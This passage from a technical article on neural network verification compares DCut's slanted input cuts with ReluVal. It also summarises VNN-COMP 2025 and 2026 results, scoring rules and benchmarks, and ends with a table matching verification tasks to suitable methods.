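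For a neuron in a deeper layer, DCut generally has only affine lower and upper bounds on the neuron's incoming value. It makes up to three subproblems: one where the lower bound is at least zero, so the neuron is active; one where the upper bound is at most zero, so it is inactive; and one for the strip in between, where it can still change state. A vertex method has no such strip because it computes the boundary exactly within each region, but DCut makes a cut only when its bounds fail to prove the property.

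Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, which splits the input box parallel to its sides, on the same 16-core computer. Across the ACAS Xu properties, DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of cases but was faster in only 11.58%, mainly because its linear programs slowed it down. In one case for property 3, it proved safety with 64 subproblems, while ReluVal needed 33,000. Of all runs, 90.62% finished in under ten seconds.

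If its bounds are correct, DCut never declares an unsafe network safe, but it is not guaranteed to finish in general. The results suggest that slanted cuts are most useful when a property depends strongly on how several inputs relate to each other.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests verifiers on shared problems. A tool earns 10 points for each correct verdict and loses 150 for each incorrect one. A tool that finishes within the time limit earns no extra points for speed. Teams choose among cloud machines of equal cost, with or without graphics processors.

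*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools. The 2026 competition had 13 tools. The table shows 2026 results for the seven tools from 2025 and the newcomer Vibecheck, taken from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Scores are for the main track, out of a maximum of 2,400.

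| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Score in 2026 | ACAS Xu cases solved in 2026 (of 186) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 1 | 2,344.0 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | Not entered | 2 | 2,278.6 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 1,813.6 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | 1,725.5 | 183 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | 1,149.5 | 177 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | 1,055.5 | 184 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | 489.3 | 183 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | 450.8 | 157 |

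The 186 ACAS Xu cases consist of properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and six other properties on one network each. Each case had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved every case, finding 139 safe and 47 unsafe, so the benchmark no longer separates the best verifiers.

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winning score. Its developers at Stony Brook University, who also maintain nnenum, built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines branch and bound with other techniques, including zonotopes and star sets.

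Judging by the teams' descriptions, no vertex-based tool took part in either year. NNV, nnenum and the new tool n2v use star sets, while PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes. The competition therefore doesn't show how Veritex would perform under the same conditions. Its scoring gives no extra credit for computing the complete unsafe input region, since one valid counterexample earns full points.

Some benchmarks are far too large for vertex methods. One tests the image classifier VGG16 with changes to anywhere from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. When every value can vary, the input box has 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ vertices. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 cases in this benchmark safe.

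Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that more neurons can change state, without changing the function the network computes. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 of its cases. The rewritten networks could be harder for a method that cuts at every activation boundary, because it would have to process extra pieces even where the network's affine map doesn't change.

Tools with high scores can still make errors. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for alpha-beta-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. They also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample just outside them. The input must now satisfy its limits exactly. If the output satisfies the unsafe conditions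 only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that found the network safe.

### Choosing a method for the task

These methods solve different problems, so their running times can't be used to rank them. For example, the time a competition tool takes to reach a verdict on ACAS Xu isn't comparable with the time the face-lattice program took in 2020 to compute every output. The choice of method depends first on what the user needs to know and then on how many inputs can vary.

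| Task | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a property holds, especially with many inputs | Branch and bound | Leaves no exact map of the unsafe inputs |
| Find all unsafe inputs and their corners, with few inputs | Vertex methods | The number of regions and vertices can grow very quickly |
| Find unsafe inputs one region at a time, or analyse the stability of a small controller | RPM | Many linear programs for each region |
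| Combine exact sets over several steps of a control system before asking about them | Hybrid zonotopes | Each question may need a hard mixed-integer program |
| Bound the share of inputs that are unsafe when exact computation takes too long | Preimage approximation | The bounds may stay loose |
| Prove a property that depends on relations between a few inputs | Slanted input cuts | Fewer subproblems may still take more time |
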